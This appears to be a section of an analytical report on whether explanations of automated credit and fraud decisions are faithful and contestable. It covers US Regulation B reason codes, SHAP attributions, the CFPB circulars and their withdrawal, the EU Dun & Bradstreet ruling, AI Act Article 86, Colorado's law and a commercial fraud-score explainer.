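The Federal Reserve Board's *Supplement I to Part 202*, the official commentary that the CFPB later took over, describes two ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose which factors to report. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who passed narrowly. Either way, it reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Other methods are acceptable if they produce results substantially similar to those of either method. The commentary sets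 no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

A lender might also count the points an applicant lost relative to the maximum. Suppose the pass mark is 55 and an applicant gets 42 points from three factors. The table shows her shortfall under each method, with the points used for comparison in brackets.

| Factor | Her points | Against the maximum | Against all applicants | Against narrow passes |
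|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 25 | 15 (40) | 12 (37) | 3 (28) |
| Card balances | 12 | 13 (25) | 8 (20) | 7 (19) |
| Length of credit history | 5 | 25 (30) | 7 (12) | 4 (9) |

The main reason is the length of her credit history under the first method, her payment history under the second and her card balances under the third. If the lender gave two reasons, each method would produce a different pair. All three lists describe the scorecard correctly because the ranking depends on the baseline, as it does with SHAP. But the lender would have trouble defending the first list, since neither approved method ranks the length of her history first. The first method does so mainly because the scorecard reserves many points for very long histories, which few applicants have.

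None of the lists shows her how to get the loan. If she reduced her card balances to match those of people who narrowly passed, she would gain 7 points and still fail with 49. She would need the full 25 points for balances to reach 55. A counterfactual would include this information, but Regulation B does not require one.

A black-box model has no points to compare, so a lender can use attributions instead. For an additive model, SHAP gives the same ranking as the commentary's comparison when both use the same reference group, either all applicants or those who narrowly passed. When features interact, there is no simple sum to compare the attributions with, and the commentary does not define "substantially similar". National Mortgage Professional's *Marketing AI Is Where The Fair-Housing Bodies Are Buried* (2026) lists Shapley values among the subjects that have dominated the mortgage industry's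 fair-lending debate.

The required reasons can be very brief. According to the Federal Reserve Board's commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. It must also disclose a factor such as the age of a car, even if the connection with creditworthiness is not obvious to the applicant. Language models are most likely to go wrong with such factors, since the weaker ones tend to replace a surprising reason with a familiar one. Phi-2's narrative about the $92,000 loan would have broken the rules because it reversed some reasons and left out the main one.

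If a lender used a credit score, its notice must list the key factors that lowered the score as well as the reasons for the decision, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains. The two lists can differ because the lender may combine a credit agency's score with income, loan size and other facts in its own model. The sample notice reproduced by CustomsMobile states that the agency played no part in the decision and cannot supply the reasons for it.

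### The American rule in December 2026

The CFPB published two circulars on how these requirements apply to complicated models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that a lender cannot excuse a missing or vague reason by saying that its algorithm is too opaque to understand. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with lenders that tick a reason on the bureau's sample form when none of the listed reasons fits well. For example, according to American Banker's *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials that use artificial intelligence*, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of their spending should describe the behaviour that counted against them, because "purchasing history" is too general.

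Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*. (In a trade article of July 2026, Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, refers to a new "Circular 2026-03" with much the same content as the 2022 circular. This is probably a mistake for the older number, and lenders should not rely on it.)

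The withdrawal did not change the rule, because the requirement that reasons accurately describe the factors scored comes from Regulation B and its commentary. The National Consumer Law Center adds that the CFPB withdrew the documents in bulk, not because it had found fault with their reasoning. Regulation B changed on 22 April 2026, but the center's letter, written in August, still describes the duty to give specific and accurate reasons as current law. Lenders no longer have the regulator's own statement of how it would apply that duty to a black-box model.

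In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned lenders that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). An accurate notice would not prevent this. If a model relies on rental history, and rental history partly stands in for race, a notice that gives "rental history" as the reason would be faithful, but the refusal would still be unfair.

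PYMNTS also notes that a rejected borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the rental record. If it came from a consumer reporting agency, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to identify the agency. The applicant can then get a free copy of the file and dispute any errors. However, the Act does not require a reason for the refusal. According to the National Consumer Law Center, people refused a flat or a bank account may therefore learn which agency supplied a report but not what in the report counted against them.

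Regulation B thus formally requires faithful reasons, but an applicant has no way to test the ones she receives. She can sue, but she would probably need the lender's model and records to prove that a stated reason was false. Bank examiners can ask for both, and PYMNTS reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. Regulation B also defines a statistically sound scoring system as one that the lender revalidates periodically to make sure it still predicts well. The definition doesn't require a similar test of the reasons, so a lender could keep an accurate model and a faulty method for explaining it.

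### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman, identified as CK, who wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and other information, and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

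The score she received indicated very good credit standing. The Vienna court saw this as a clear sign that the information was false, since the actual assessment had led to her being refused. The remark about equal weighting would not have helped her much even if it was true, because she still could not tell whether her age, address or sex had lowered her score.

The Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor and the ranges within which different people would receive the same value. To let CK check this information, the company would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With this, a statistician could recompute CK's score and confirm that the formula also produced the others, but most customers could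 not.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The ruling therefore requires an explanation to be both faithful and intelligible. A SHAP table might fail because few customers could read it, and a fluent narrative would fail if it misdescribed how the company had reached the score.

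The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A regulator with access to the model can check such a claim by rerunning the model on the counterfactual input. But if the company chooses which changes to report, it can mislead without stating anything false. For example, it could tell CK that a higher income would have helped but omit that a different address would have too.

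Companies often say that a fuller explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The reviewing body can therefore check whether an explanation is faithful, which the person usually cannot do from a short summary. The Court also found that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

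Enforcement can be very slow, however. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, and more than five years later the Court of Justice was still answering questions about how to enforce that decision. Its judgment left the court in Vienna to decide what the company had to send CK.

The right also applies only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A lender therefore cannot always avoid the right by having an employee approve each refusal.

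### Article 86 and Colorado's law

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions in which people play a larger part. If an organisation uses a high-risk AI system's output to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person considers the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or evaluate students' work. The Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so an analyst's decision to block a payment based on such a system's output would not normally qualify.

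For a loan in a review band, an explanation under Article 86 might give the applicant's score, the threshold and what the loan officer considered besides the score. This would tell the applicant how much the officer relied on the software, which attributions leave out. The article does not contain the Court's words "actually applied", although an explanation that misstates the main elements of a decision could hardly count as meaningful. The article also gives the applicant no access to the model, so she would need a regulator or a court to check the explanation.

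Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. For uses such as credit scoring, those rules would apply from December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not change the date for Article 86, but the right it grants would be hard to use before those rules apply.

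Colorado has taken another approach in an amended law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to disclose clearly that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes. Covering new accounts is significant because federal law often gives people who are refused an account no right to a reason.

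An applicant who saw all 17 inputs to Pratama and Tseng's credit model would not know which of them had mattered to her score. She could still check them for errors without access to the model, because she knows her own income and whether she has missed a payment. She could not check attributions this way. Disclosing the data, one of the duties Crosman describes, therefore does more to expose false records than false explanations, and a bank could do it in full and still give the wrong reason for a refusal.

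### Whether a faithful reason helps someone contest a decision

The Court of Justice based the right to an explanation on its purpose of letting people challenge automated decisions. The National Consumer Law Center similarly wants people to be able to correct errors and improve their prospects. An attribution can be faithful without serving either purpose well.

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant and correctly tells her that the main reason was a recent missed payment. If she never missed a payment, this helps her find the error in her record. But even if the record is accurate, the model may give the missed payment too much weight. People in her line of work may often be paid late, miss a payment and then catch up, which would make a missed payment a poor predictor of whether they will default. The attribution for the missed payment would be the same whether or not the model was right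 to weight it so heavily, because it describes only how the model used that information.

To show that the model was wrong about people like her, a loan applicant would need figures on how often similar borrowers had repaid. The lender has those figures for the people it accepted, but nobody knows whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Attributions can help someone contest a decision by directing her to the record most worth checking, and they are sometimes enough to reveal that a lender considered something it should not have. They are much weaker evidence about whether the model's use of a correct record was justified, so a lawyer who treats a list of attributions as a justification for the decision relies on it too heavily.

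A lender could make its reasons easier to contest by stating the recorded fact, such as a payment 60 days late in March, and a counterfactual. The applicant could check the late payment against her bank statements, and an examiner could check the counterfactual by running the model again. They would learn more from these checks than from the words "payment history", though neither check would establish that the model was fair.

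### A commercial product that explains fraud scores

Fraud teams can already buy software that writes explanations of risk scores. Socure's *GenAI Explainability* documents a tool for analysts who use the company's identity and fraud checks. An analyst opens a case, clicks "Explain" beside a fraud, email or address score, and gets a plain-language summary of the risk signals and features that influenced the score most. The tool is free and on by default.

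Socure saves each summary with the case instead of regenerating it, so a manager who reviews the decision later will see the same text as the analyst. This is useful for an audit because regenerated text would often vary. But a saved summary can still be wrong. Socure lets analysts report summaries they consider inaccurate, which will mostly catch the ones that sound wrong. Analysts have little reason to report a plausible summary that reverses the effect of a feature.

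The only performance figures in the documentation are for speed. A new summary takes 5 to 10 seconds to appear, and a saved one takes 1 to 2 seconds. Socure says analysts can resolve cases in minutes instead of hours, but gives no trial or comparison to support this. It also gives no figures for how often the summaries match the features behind the score, and does not explain how it determines which features influenced the score most.

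Socure states that the feature does not affect decision outcomes. The summaries presumably don't affect the score, which exists before anyone clicks the button, but they may affect the analyst's decision. Socure's claim that they help analysts resolve cases implies that they play some part in it. In Bono's trial with security analysts, a false verdict and rationale caused many analysts to miss attacks they would otherwise have caught.

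Customers cannot easily test the summaries in Socure's test environment, which returns preset scores and does not support the feature. The company plans to add prewritten explanations there, but these would only show what the product looks like. A fraud team could instead save the summaries from real cases and compare them with the reason codes and outcomes it can see. To find out whether the features named in a summary drove the score, the team would need Socure to rerun some cases with those features changed.

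### What complaints and enforcement records can show

The public record contains more about missing explanations than about false ones. According to the National Consumer Law Center, the Federal Reserve Board listed failures to send the notices required by the Fair Credit Reporting Act among the most common consumer violations its examiners found in 2022. An examiner can discover a missing notice by looking through a file, but a false reason is much harder to find because a letter that gives one looks the same as an accurate letter.

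Courts have also made the notice rules harder to enforce. The center reports that many courts have interpreted a 2003 amendment to the Fair Credit Reporting Act as preventing consumers from suing over missing notices. That leaves enforcement to regulators, whose priorities can change.

In the largest case the center describes, the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo in 2022 to pay $160 million to more than a million people for improperly freezing or closing their accounts between 2011 and 2016. The bank had suspected fraudulent deposits, largely on the basis of an automated detection system. The case shows that acting on such a system's output can harm many people, but it doesn't show that the system's reasons were unfaithful, since a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong score.

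Complaints about closed bank accounts more than doubled after 2017, and many customers said they had received no explanation. The center attributes part of the rise in closures and freezes to automated fraud detection. The number of complaints cannot establish that, because it also depends on how many people have accounts and know where to complain. The figures will also become harder to study because the CFPB has announced that it will stop publishing complaint narratives and data charts.

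American law forbids a bank that reports a customer's transactions to the authorities as suspicious to tell the customer about the report, so some banks cannot fully explain their actions even if they want to. The center cites a survey of large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group. The banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 such reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up with the bank on about 4% of its reports. The institute concludes that 90% to 95% of the people reported were probably innocent, but this does not follow, because the police may use a report without telling the bank. The survey is better evidence that most alerts do not lead to a report than that most reports are wrong.

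Complaints are a poor guide to how often stated reasons are false, because someone who receives a convincing false reason is unlikely to complain. To estimate that rate, an examiner would have to draw a random sample of notices, including those nobody had questioned, and rerun the lender's model with the stated factors changed.
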